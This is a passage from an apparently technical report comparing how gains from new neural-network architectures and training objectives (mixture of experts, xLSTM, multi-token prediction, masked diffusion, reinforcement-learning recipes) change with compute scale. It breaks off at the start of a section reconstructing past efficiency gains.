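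Compute-equivalent gains avoid this problem and can be estimated from the published losses. The table below gives each variant's gain over the plain Transformer at the variant's own loss. The Transformer's compute at that loss is interpolated between its published sizes on a logarithmic scale. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so compute per step can stand in for total training compute.

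| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch (mixture of experts) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Gated linear units | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | – |
| Funnel Transformer | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | – | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Lightweight convolutions | – | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
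| Performer | – | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | – |

A dash means there was no such model or its loss was outside the plain Transformer's range. The plain Transformers run from 16 million parameters (Tiny) to 2.9 billion (XL). The estimates are rough, since changing a single loss by 0.02 changes a gain at the larger sizes by 10–20%.

Gated linear units, which let one signal inside the network scale another, have a roughly constant gain of 1.3 until the largest size, XL, where the gain disappears. Tay and colleagues describe their scaling as similar to the plain Transformer's and slightly worse. Developers still adopted them, and Gundlach and colleagues count a version of them among the standard features of a modern Transformer. When Gundlach's team removed it along with three other newer components, the exponent barely changed. The missing gain at XL may therefore be noise or specific to that model.

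The mixture of softmaxes, which blends several output distributions, looks similar to the Transformer up to the Large model size. At XL, it reached a loss of 1.45 against the Transformer's 1.49 but used 76% more compute, so its lower loss is not evidence of better efficiency.

The designs that moved further from standard attention mostly did worse relative to the Transformer as models grew. Lightweight convolutions, which combine each token only with its neighbours, came close to the Transformer at the smallest size, with a loss of 2.50 against 2.47, but at XL they needed almost seven times as much compute to reach the same loss. The Performer was worse at the smallest size, and the gap widened at each larger size. The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, scored slightly better than the plain Transformer at the two smallest sizes on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding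 tests, but at XL it scored 78.3 against the Transformer's 81.5.

Of these alternatives, only Switch shows a gain that clearly grows with scale. Small tests would have made new architectures look too good more often than too bad.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Switch is the exception in the table. Its gain rises from 1.2 to 1.9 over the first four sizes and then drops to 0.7. Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled the largest model badly and that it does not represent the design's potential. That model had twice as many layers and four times as many experts as the one before it. Their fitted slope for Switch is 0.23, the second-lowest in the study. Anyone who relied on that slope would conclude that mixture-of-experts models scale badly, even though Switch's gain grew with size until the last model.

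Later studies also disagreed about mixture-of-experts models. Aidan Clark and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in 2022 that the advantage of these models shrinks as they grow. Jakub Krajewski and colleagues found in 2024 that it widens, and attributed the earlier result partly to training models of all sizes on the same number of tokens. A model with many experts has far more parameters to train, so the extra parameters help less if the amount of text doesn't grow with the model. Tay and colleagues also trained every model for the same number of steps, which may have held back their largest Switch model.

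The two studies that Forethought cites also found that the gain grows with compute, but their estimates are much higher than the 1.9 for Switch, and the higher of the two comes from the smaller compute budget. The designs and baselines differ too much to give a single figure, so the size of the gain is less certain than its growth.

Mixture-of-experts models still use attention and the same training objective, and most of the rest of the network is unchanged. An architectural change smaller than the one from the LSTM to the Transformer can therefore produce a gain that depends on scale.

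### Convolutional networks and Transformers for images

In vision, the older architecture is the convolutional network, which applies the same filter to small patches everywhere in an image. This builds in the assumptions, called inductive biases, that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. The Vision Transformer has weaker inductive biases. It cuts an image into patches, treats them like tokens, and has to learn most of the spatial relations from data.

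Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer in 2020 and found that it did worse than convolutional networks after pretraining on a smaller image collection but better after pretraining on a much larger one. For a few years this was a standard example of an architecture that outperforms existing ones only at scale. In 2023, however, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that convolutional networks could match Vision Transformers when pretrained with comparable compute.

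*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found a related pattern in how closely a network's internal activity matches that of the brain areas primates use to recognise objects. ResNet and EfficientNet, two fully convolutional designs, matched the brain activity fairly well even before training and used compute more efficiently than the Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt. The more flexible networks needed more data to catch up, and larger training datasets eventually reduced the differences. These results are only indirect evidence about which network is better at a task, because a network can resemble the brain more closely without being more accurate.

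Both comparisons fit a simple account in which a good built-in assumption reduces the data a model needs, but helps less once there is enough data to learn the same thing. The more flexible architecture then catches up, but it takes a growing lead only if the assumption was partly wrong. Convolution is a good assumption for images but a poor one for text, where the relevant word may be hundreds of tokens away. This may be why the convolutional networks kept up in vision but fell far behind in the text experiments.

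### Recurrent and linear-attention challengers

Standard attention compares every token with every other, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the context length. Several newer designs instead carry a fixed-size memory forward, as the LSTM did, but can be trained in parallel. These include state-space models such as Mamba, linear-attention models, and the xLSTM.

The most thorough comparison is between the xLSTM and the Transformer. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 292 Llama-2-style Transformers and 380 xLSTMs on the same filtered web text. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the runs used 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget.

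It is harder to tell whether the xLSTM's lead grows with compute. At 22 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio recommended in the Chinchilla paper, the fitted exponents were 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer. At higher ratios, the Transformer's exponent was also higher, by 0.001 or 0.002. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the xLSTM's gain shrinks by about 5–14% for every tenfold increase in compute.

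But the fits leave out the irreducible loss, and that omission alone can produce such a difference. Suppose both architectures follow the Chinchilla formula, with an irreducible loss of 1.69 and a true compute exponent of 0.154, and one has a constant compute gain of 1.5. At the budget where the weaker architecture's loss is 2.7, a power law without the irreducible loss would have an apparent exponent of about 0.058 for the weaker architecture and 0.055 for the stronger. The published exponents are therefore consistent with either a constant or a slowly shrinking lead, and they do not support the idea that the xLSTM needs large compute to show its value.

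Beck and colleagues attribute the lead to the xLSTM's memory operation, which needs less compute than attention and so allows a larger model at the same budget. When they plotted the best model at each budget, xLSTMs and Transformers of the same size had nearly the same loss, so the advantage comes mostly from using less compute per parameter.

This has a consequence for scaling. In the operation count used by Kaplan and colleagues, the cost of attention over the context, relative to the rest of a Transformer, is

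$$\frac{n_{\text{ctx}}}{12\,d}$$

where $n_{\text{ctx}}$ is the context length and $d$ is the width of the model. With the 8,192 tokens that Beck's team mainly used, this part takes 40% of the compute in a model of width 1,024, 14% at width 4,096 and 4% at width 16,384. If the context stays the same, there is less and less to save as models grow. If the context grows to 131,072 tokens, the share in the widest of these models is back to 40%. Beck and colleagues did find that the xLSTM's advantage was larger at longer contexts, in tests from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. So this gain depends on scale, but the relevant scale is the length of the context more than the amount of training compute.

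Other results for this group suggest small differences in training efficiency. Beck and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues in which linear-complexity architectures scaled about as well as Transformers, and one by Poli and colleagues in which hybrids of the two did better than Transformers alone. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that its hybrid Kimi Linear, which keeps full attention in one layer out of four, outperformed a full-attention model trained with the same recipe. These results are much better than the Performer's in 2022, so the Performer's failure does not rule out every form of attention that uses less compute.

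The largest run in the xLSTM study used about one six-thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so the results stop well short of the frontier. xLSTM's lead stayed constant over four and a half orders of magnitude of compute. That is good evidence that the lead would last through one more order of magnitude, but weaker evidence that it would last through the nearly four needed to reach Grok 4's scale.

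### Loss and capability

Most of these comparisons use loss, but two architectures with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Three of Tay and colleagues' models reached a pretraining loss of 1.61 but had very different SuperGLUE scores after fine-tuning. The Large plain Transformer scored 78.3. The XL Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the network, scored 68.0, and the XL MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in the part that reads the input, scored 58.9.

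Some of the spread in such scores is noise. The Large models with gated linear units and with a mixture of softmaxes also had equal loss and compute, yet scored 74.3 and 79.7. A gap of 19 points is much larger than this 5.4-point difference. Tay and colleagues suggest that many SuperGLUE tasks require the model to compare two parts of the input, which attention does well and convolution does not.

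Whether an architecture beats the plain Transformer at equal compute can depend on the measure. The Large Switch model, a mixture of experts, has a gain of 1.9 by loss, meaning a plain Transformer would need 1.9 times as much compute to predict text equally well. By the same interpolation, a plain Transformer would need only about 0.8 times the Switch model's compute to match its SuperGLUE score of 75.8.

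The xLSTM comparison includes no tests on tasks, which is a particular problem because xLSTM's fixed-size memory must discard information when the context is long. That may barely affect average loss, since most tokens depend mainly on nearby text, but a task that requires one detail from a long document would expose it. The speech comparison has the same limitation, since Droppo and Elibol left the link between loss and speech recognition to later work.

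### Tuning and hardware

Established architectures benefit from years of work on learning rates, initial settings and ways of making models larger, so a test that gives a new architecture the same settings may favour the established one. Tay's team followed the conventions of Google's T5 Transformer and scaled the rival architectures in a similar way where it could. The largest Switch model did badly because of how the team enlarged it. ALBERT, which saves memory by using the same parameters in every layer, scaled poorly, perhaps partly because the team shared those parameters between the two halves of the network as well.

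The bias can also favor the new architecture. Beck and colleagues took their shared training recipe from an earlier xLSTM model, and several of them work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM. They tuned learning rates at selected sizes, and their Transformer results closely match an independent study of how the best model size grows with compute, so the Transformer baseline was probably not badly handicapped. But they acknowledge that fully matching the Chinchilla exponents would have required tuning every size separately, which they lacked the resources to do. Tuning can therefore change the slope of a scaling curve as well as its height, and the xLSTM's lead is small enough for this to matter.

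The Google study found that Google's standard Transformer scaled best, and the xLSTM study found the best results for the xLSTM. Both results could be correct, but the pattern suggests that each team may have tuned its own architecture better than the others. A comparison in which specialists in each architecture tuned its models would be more convincing.

The Transformer also runs efficiently on current hardware, an advantage that FLOP counts don't measure. Graphics chips and Google's TPUs are fastest at large, parallel matrix multiplications, and programmers have worked hard to make attention run well on them. In Tay's experiments, the Large Universal Transformer did about 20% less arithmetic per step than the plain Transformer but took more than twice as long. The XL Switch model did about a third less arithmetic but took around 60% longer. Developers pay for chip time, so a new design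 with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 may save no money if it does half as much arithmetic per second on the same chips.

Part of this disadvantage is temporary. The xLSTM's developers wrote their own low-level code for it, and with a 16,000-token prompt their models now produce the first token 30–50% sooner than Transformers of the same size. Writing such code takes specialists and time, but not a frontier training run, so an architecture that seems to need scale may instead need more engineering work.

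### Which architectures get tested

Researchers seldom publish failed architectures, and companies usually keep their best ones private. The studies above mostly cover designs that looked promising in small experiments. Some of those early successes were partly luck or depended on the models being small, so disappointing results at larger sizes are likely. Selecting for early promise also excludes most designs that, like method B, do poorly in small experiments, because their inventors would have had little reason to continue.

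The near absence in Tay's study of architectures that win only at large scale is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. It is better evidence that, among published ideas, large gains that appear only at scale are unusual and small leads that shrink are common. The Transformer overtook the LSTM at a very small size in speech and below the tested range in the fits for text, so small experiments were enough to show that it was ahead, though not how large its lead would become.

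The following table sets out the main comparisons with their ranges.

| Study | What it compared | Scale range | Effect of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Several architectures in four domains | Two to three orders of magnitude in data | Curves stay parallel |
| Kaplan and colleagues | LSTM and Transformer, text | About 0.4 to 300 million parameters in the comparison by token position | Transformer wins as models grow |
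| Droppo and Elibol | LSTM and Transformer, speech | Transformers of about 0.4 to 65 million parameters | LSTM ahead when small; Transformer steeper |
| Tay and colleagues | Ten architectures, text | 15 million to 40 billion parameters | Most rivals lose ground; gated units roughly constant; mixture of experts gains until the largest model |
| *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* | Convolutional and more flexible networks, images | Several model and dataset sizes | Early lead of convolutional networks shrinks with data |
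| Beck and colleagues | xLSTM and Transformer, text | 80 million to 7 billion parameters; 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP | xLSTM ahead throughout; lead constant or slowly shrinking |

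## Scaling experiments on training objectives

A new training objective is harder to judge than a new architecture because it usually changes what the loss measures. Published comparisons of objectives also cover fewer methods and mostly smaller ranges of compute, but they include some of the clearest cases of a method that performs worse than current methods at small scale and better at large scale.

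### Next-token prediction as the standard

Next-token prediction rests on an identity of probability theory. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the negative logarithm is a sum:

$$-\log p(x_1,\dots,x_L) = -\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})$$

The loss is this sum divided by the number of tokens. For models that work this way, called autoregressive models, the loss is an exact measure of how well they predict text.

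Training losses can't be compared directly between models with different objectives. A model that must predict the next four tokens at once has a higher total loss, even if it is a better model, because the later tokens are harder to guess. A model that fills in blanks can see the words on both sides, which makes some predictions easier. Researchers therefore either calculate the probability each model assigns to the whole text, or a bound on it, or test the models on tasks instead. The choice of method can change how much better a new objective appears, and sometimes whether it appears better at all.

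### Predicting several tokens at once

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave a model several output heads on top of a shared network. At each position the shared network processes the text so far, and each head uses the result to predict a different one of the next $n$ tokens. The loss adds up their errors:

$$L_n = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_{t+i} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

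After training, a developer can discard every head except the first and use the model as an ordinary next-token predictor. Predicting further ahead is meant to make the shared network learn more than local patterns.

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, on at least 91 billion tokens of code. They compared models trained to predict several future tokens at once with models trained to predict only the next token, using two sets of programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval. The small multi-token models did worse than next-token models of the same size, and the large ones did better. At 13 billion parameters, the multi-token model solved 17% more MBPP problems and 12% more HumanEval problems than the next-token model. They suspect that researchers had overlooked multi-token prediction because it is useful only at scale.

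This is close to the pattern of the hypothetical method B, but compute itself may not be the cause. To keep parameter counts equal, the team removed one layer from the shared network for every extra head. Small models have fewer layers, so they lost a larger share of their shared network, which could explain some of the early disadvantage.

The models also saw different amounts of text relative to their size. With 91 billion tokens, a model of 300 million parameters sees about 300 tokens per parameter, and one of 13 billion sees about 7. The advantage might therefore depend on a model having seen little text for its size. Other results from Gloeckle and colleagues also suggest this. After 200 billion tokens of code, a 7-billion-parameter model that predicted four tokens scored 33.8% on MBPP, against 30.0% for next-token prediction. After a trillion tokens, in four passes over the data, the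 scores were 43.1% and 40.7%, and a 1.2-point lead on HumanEval had disappeared.

The results on ordinary language are mixed. At 7 billion parameters, predicting two tokens made no difference on six standard benchmarks, and predicting four made the model slightly worse. Both versions were better at summarising, but their advantage shrank as the training text grew from 200 to 500 billion tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two-token model was ahead after 200 billion tokens but behind after 500 billion.

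In one experiment, by contrast, two-token prediction helped only the smaller models. The team trained models of 1 million to 1 billion parameters on children's stories and tested whether they could complete an unfamiliar name that had appeared earlier in the text. Two-token prediction greatly improved the smallest models' results, but the advantage disappeared at about 100 million parameters. The model size at which an objective helps can therefore depend on the skill being tested.

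The unit of prediction matters too. When 7-billion-parameter models read text byte by byte, predicting eight bytes at a time instead of one raised the MBPP score from 19.3% to 32.3%, a far larger gain than with ordinary tokens. Predicting the next byte often only requires finishing a word, so looking further ahead helps more. Researchers have since tried more abstract targets. *LightMTP* (2026), a latent version of multi-token prediction, cites papers from the same year on predicting the next concept and on predicting summaries of upcoming text.

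The experiment is good evidence that small models can mislead researchers about this objective. However, the coding scores do not give a compute-equivalent gain, so they are weak evidence about how fast the gain grows.

### The compute cost of masked diffusion

A masked diffusion model learns by filling in hidden tokens. For each training text, the developer draws a share $t$ between 0 and 1 at random and hides each token with probability $t$. The model sees the remaining tokens on both sides and predicts the hidden ones. The standard loss is

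$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

The model generates text by starting with every position hidden and filling in several at each step, which can be much faster than generating one token at a time.

The model must learn to predict text in any order, which is harder than next-token prediction. The loss is the model's average error over random orders, which is only an upper bound on the negative log-probability it assigns to the text. A high loss can mean that the model is poor or that the bound is loose.

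Early studies found that diffusion language models needed many times more compute than autoregressive models to perform as well, and that the ratio stayed roughly constant as compute grew. *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (2023) tested continuous diffusion, which adds numerical noise to a representation of the text instead of hiding tokens. Its models improved with compute about as fast as autoregressive models but needed 64 times as much to match them. In *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024), Nie, Zhu and colleagues found that masked diffusion models needed about 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models and improved at a similar rate between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP.

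Masked diffusion needed 16 times as much compute to match next-token prediction at every tested budget, so its disadvantage was scale-invariant, with a compute-equivalent gain of about 0.06. If this factor held at the frontier, matching a next-token run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and scaling up both methods would not help diffusion overtake.

Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, later reduced the compute masked diffusion needs from 16 to 14 times that of next-token prediction. They did this by removing the $1/t$ weighting during training, which makes the training signal less noisy. They also tested two other kinds of diffusion. Duo, which replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them, needed 23 times the compute of next-token prediction, and Eso-LM, which is designed to generate text faster, needed 32 times.

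Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report the largest reductions in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They trained about 1,700 models over the same range of budgets. They first changed only how the models were scored. A diffusion model usually writes by filling in the position where it is most confident, then the next most confident, and so on. They fed the true tokens to the model in that order and added up its errors, which gives an exact probability for the text. This lowered the factor from 17.8 to 12.8 without retraining the models.

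They then changed the method to block diffusion, which divides the text into short blocks, generates them from left to right, and uses diffusion only inside each block. A further change splits the network into one part that reads the finished text and another that fills in the current block. The table gives the compute each version needs at 10²⁰ FLOP, as a multiple of what next-token prediction needs for the same score.

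| Version of masked diffusion | Scored by the bound | Scored exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text at once | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, single network | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, split network | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 16 tokens, split network | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, split network | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, split network | 4.2 | 3.0 |

A block of one token would amount to next-token prediction, so smaller blocks narrow the gap partly by making the method less like diffusion. The study may also favor its supervisor's own methods, since Volodymyr Kuleshov, one of its two supervisors, co-wrote the papers that introduced block diffusion and the split network. The team followed Nie's recipe in using one learning rate and batch size throughout, and did not tune them for each model size.

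### Whether diffusion gains on next-token prediction

In the exact scoring by Wang and colleagues, the fitted compute exponents are 0.0618 for next-token prediction and 0.0659 for whole-text diffusion. If these exponents held at larger scales, the factor of 12.8 would shrink by about 14% for every tenfold increase in compute. The two curves would cross somewhere around 10³⁶ or 10³⁷ FLOP, billions of times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

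Even this slow convergence may be an artefact of the fits, which leave out the irreducible loss. As with the xLSTM, this omission makes the loss curve of the method with the higher loss look steeper. A constant factor between the methods, combined with an irreducible loss of about 0.8, would produce the same difference in exponents. At a budget three times larger than any in the fits, the loss gap between next-token prediction and diffusion in 16-token blocks was 0.262, and the predicted gap was 0.257.

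Better evidence of a changing gap comes from comparing two kinds of diffusion. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, 2025) compared masked diffusion with uniform diffusion, which replaces tokens with random ones, as Duo does. Uniform diffusion is harder because the model must also work out which tokens are wrong. Its loss was 3.2% higher than masked diffusion's at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.7% higher at 10²¹. Given the paper's fitted exponent for masked diffusion, this means uniform diffusion needed about 1.9 times as much compute to match masked diffusion at the smaller scale and about 1.4 times as much at the larger. The ratio of Sahoo's figures for the two kinds, 23 to 14, is about 1.6, which falls between these two values.

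If the trend continued, uniform diffusion would overtake masked diffusion at around 10²⁴ FLOP. Von Rütte and colleagues suggest that uniform diffusion needs a larger model to do well because it builds in fewer assumptions about how to produce text. The same explanation fits the flexible image networks, which caught up with convolutional ones as data grew.

Von Rütte and colleagues also suggest that diffusion could overtake next-token prediction at very large scale, but their evidence is indirect. Their largest model, which had 10 billion parameters and was trained with 10²² FLOP, fell on the trend line of autoregressive models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Those models used different data and a different tokenizer, and the researchers warn that the scores are not directly comparable. Direct comparisons on shared text give little reason to expect a crossover.

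### Loss against task scores

Nie and colleagues reported that a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters beat TinyLlama, an autoregressive model of the same size trained with equivalent compute, on four of eight benchmarks. A tie at equal compute is hard to reconcile with a sixteenfold disadvantage. Later comparisons mostly support the loss figures. In Wang's study, the methods ranked in nearly the same order by average accuracy on eight benchmarks as by exact loss, with next-token prediction first. Exact scoring raised the diffusion models' accuracy by about a point at most, so a loose bound explains little of their deficit on such tests.

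Sahoo and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 2.1 trillion tokens each. The next-token model led on all six benchmarks that compare the probabilities a model assigns to given answers. On ARC-easy, a set of school science questions, the next-token model scored 72.7% and the best diffusion model scored 53.4%. After further training on school mathematics, Duo, a diffusion model, scored 65.8% on GSM8K and the next-token model scored 62.9%. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so the standard error of that difference is roughly 1.9 points, and Duo's lead could be due to chance.

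They also compared the models on speed and text quality. Models trained on next-token prediction wrote the best text, while Duo and Eso-LM were better where high speed mattered more. A diffusion model may therefore be worth building even if it takes more compute to train, but the reason would be that it is cheaper to run, not that it is more capable for the same training compute.

### When text is scarce

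The early diffusion studies trained every model on fresh text, so a diffusion model with a larger compute budget also saw more data. The factor of 16 could therefore reflect a need for compute, data or both. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu et al., 2025) separated the two by limiting the training data to 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens. It trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models for up to 800 passes over the same text.

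Next-token prediction did better than diffusion at the compute budget that the Chinchilla rule recommends for the amount of data used. With more passes over the data, the next-token models began to memorise the text and did worse on new text. The diffusion models kept improving and overtook them at all three data sizes. With 100 million tokens, the best next-token model was trained for 50 passes and the best diffusion model for 500.

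Prabhudesai and colleagues describe the falling value of repetition with a formula from earlier work:

$$D' = U\left[1 + R\left(1-e^{-(E-1)/R}\right)\right]$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $E$ the number of passes over them, and $D'$ the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant $R$, about 15 for next-token prediction and 500 for diffusion, sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With 100 million unique tokens, 50 passes are worth about 1.5 billion fresh tokens to a next-token model, and 500 passes are worth about 32 billion to a diffusion model. More passes can raise these totals to at most 1.6 billion and 50 billion. Diffusion models probably gain more from repetition because each pass hides different tokens, so the model has to make new predictions from the same text.

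The compute at which diffusion models overtake autoregressive ones rises as a power of the amount of training text. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the crossover comes later with more or better data and earlier with larger models. In their largest test, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook its autoregressive counterpart on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code. Each model was trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens in total, or 150 passes over the data, which takes about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP.

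That is roughly 500 times the Chinchilla-style compute budget for 10 billion tokens. If the same ratio held at 10 trillion tokens, diffusion would overtake at no more than about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, thirty times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The ratio may well change with a thousand times more data, so this is only a rough guide to when frontier developers might benefit.

It is less clear that the objective itself causes this advantage. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that next-token models can learn from repeated text as well as diffusion models, and sometimes better, when trained with dropout and weight decay, two standard defences against memorisation. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to the inputs or parameters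 helped next-token models but did not close the gap with diffusion models.

Prabhudesai's team used a weight decay of 0.1, the usual value, for every model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) found that the best value for large next-token models on scarce data is about 30 times higher, so the next-token baseline in the diffusion comparison was probably weaker than it could have been. A fair test would tune weight decay and dropout for both objectives at each model size and number of passes over the data. If diffusion still won, the case for it would be much stronger.

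### Spending compute to save data

Kim and colleagues kept next-token prediction and asked how best to use 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With the standard recipe, larger models eventually got worse, and the best loss was 3.75. With carefully tuned weight decay, loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. They then trained several models separately and combined their predictions, a technique called ensembling. The estimated limit for combining many large models is 3.17, and the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it.

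Those limits assume unlimited compute. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the result of training on 3.75 times as much text. If each model made 16 passes over the data, as their tuning rule implies, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training on 200 million tokens under the Chinchilla rule would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth as much.

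Ensembling on this scale was the best method tested when the amount of text was fixed. It would be a very poor choice for a developer with plenty of fresh text, since training on more text would take far less compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the wrong measure of ensembling's benefit when text is fixed, because it measures compute saved and the developer wants to use more.

The saving in data looked about the same from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, so it may not depend on the amount of data, though achieving it takes a lot of compute. A single small model with 300 million parameters, trained on text generated by an ensemble of eight models, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

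Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while compute for pretraining grows fourfold. If both trends continue, methods designed to use a lot of compute to learn more from each token will become more attractive, even if they perform worse than current methods at equal compute.

### Changes of objective that paid off cheaply

*Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) continued training PaLM, a family of Google language models, with UL2R, a mixture of tasks that includes filling in missing stretches of text. The extra training used about 0.1% more compute and improved PaLM's scaling curve on many tasks. The resulting model, U-PaLM, did better than PaLM on reasoning and English-language tests.

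Developers can thus benefit from some new objectives without another large training run. But U-PaLM's additional training, at 0.1% of the compute for PaLM's largest model, which has 540 billion parameters, is still a large experiment by academic standards. The method also starts from a model that has already been trained, so the 0.1% excludes most of the compute needed to build the whole system.

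ELECTRA is a better example of an objective that helps when compute is limited. It builds on BERT, a Google model that learned by filling in hidden tokens, which made up 15% of a text. In *ELECTRA* (2020), a small generator replaces some tokens with plausible alternatives, and a second network judges whether each token is original. The second network therefore learns from every token instead of only 15% of them. According to *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), ELECTRA matched BERT with half the compute.

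ELECTRA's developers also trained a small version with 1/135 of the pretraining compute of BERT's large model. People could therefore try the idea with few resources, although the ratio compares budgets and is not a compute-equivalent gain. Developers keep the network that judges tokens and discard the one that produces them, so ELECTRA is suited to classifying or analysing text and is not a direct substitute for a model that writes.

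### Slopes and ceilings in reinforcement learning

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning after a model has learned from text. The model writes answers, a checker or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The loss is the formula that turns scores into adjustments. Its value doesn't help much in comparing methods, so researchers plot the scores against compute instead.

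Khatri's team did this on a large scale in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), with more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They fitted S-shaped curves, because a score such as the share of correct answers cannot rise forever. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in its account of their work, gives the formula as

$$r(C) = r_0 + \frac{A-r_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

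where $r_0$ is the starting score, $A$ the ceiling, $B$ the steepness, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which half of the total gain has arrived. A change of loss or recipe can make training more efficient, raise the ceiling, or do one at the expense of the other.

Suppose two recipes start at 20% correct and both have $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 55% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 65% and reaches half its gain after 2,000. After 500 GPU-hours, the first leads by 32% to 29%. The curves cross at 2,500 GPU-hours. Beyond 7,000, the second scores above 55%, which the first can't reach with any amount of compute, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value.

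In Khatri's results, according to the survey, letting the model write longer answers and using larger batches both raised the performance ceiling but made early progress less efficient. A developer who judged them only by the score after a short run could reject both. Model size mattered most: a large mixture-of-experts model matched the performance of an 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. That comparison excludes the compute used to pretrain the larger model.

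ScaleRL is a training recipe that combines existing techniques. It builds on GRPO, a method that judges each answer against other answers to the same question, and uses a loss called CISPO, which limits how strongly any one token can affect an update. In a 100,000 GPU-hour run on the 8-billion-parameter model, ScaleRL's scores closely followed a curve extrapolated from the earlier part of the run. Because ScaleRL combines several changes, this result alone does not show how much the loss contributed.

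Checking a recipe this way takes a lot of compute for a university group but little for a frontier developer. The whole study used about 1/600 of the GPU time that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, if the chips were comparable. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) studies how best to scale the compute used to sample answers.

### How the evidence compares with that on architectures

The evidence on objectives is weaker than the evidence on architectures. The direct comparisons between diffusion and next-token prediction extend from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than two orders of magnitude, while the xLSTM comparison covers four and a half. The diffusion comparisons show that diffusion has a large disadvantage that stays constant as compute increases. No one has found a difference in scaling slope between objectives that is as well supported as the one between the LSTM and the Transformer. The results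 on multi-token prediction come mainly from one team and one kind of task.

Multi-token prediction overtook next-token prediction as models grew without a matching increase in text. Diffusion overtook next-token prediction as models trained repeatedly on a fixed supply of text. Neither experiment increased model size and fresh data together, as a developer with enough text would. The results support the idea that some objectives need large amounts of compute to win when data are limited, but they don't show whether the same is true when data are plentiful.

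## Reconstructing where past efficiency gains came from

Controlled comparisons can show that the gain from a change grows with compute, but not how much of the past decade's progress came from such changes. To work that out, researchers need an estimate of the total efficiency gain and a way to divide it among the innovations that produced it. Most of them try to explain the 22,000-fold gain estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024).

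### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues collected test results for language models published between 2012 and 2023, and found enough information to use 231 of them. The tests measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which newer models make better use of their parameters and data:

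$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

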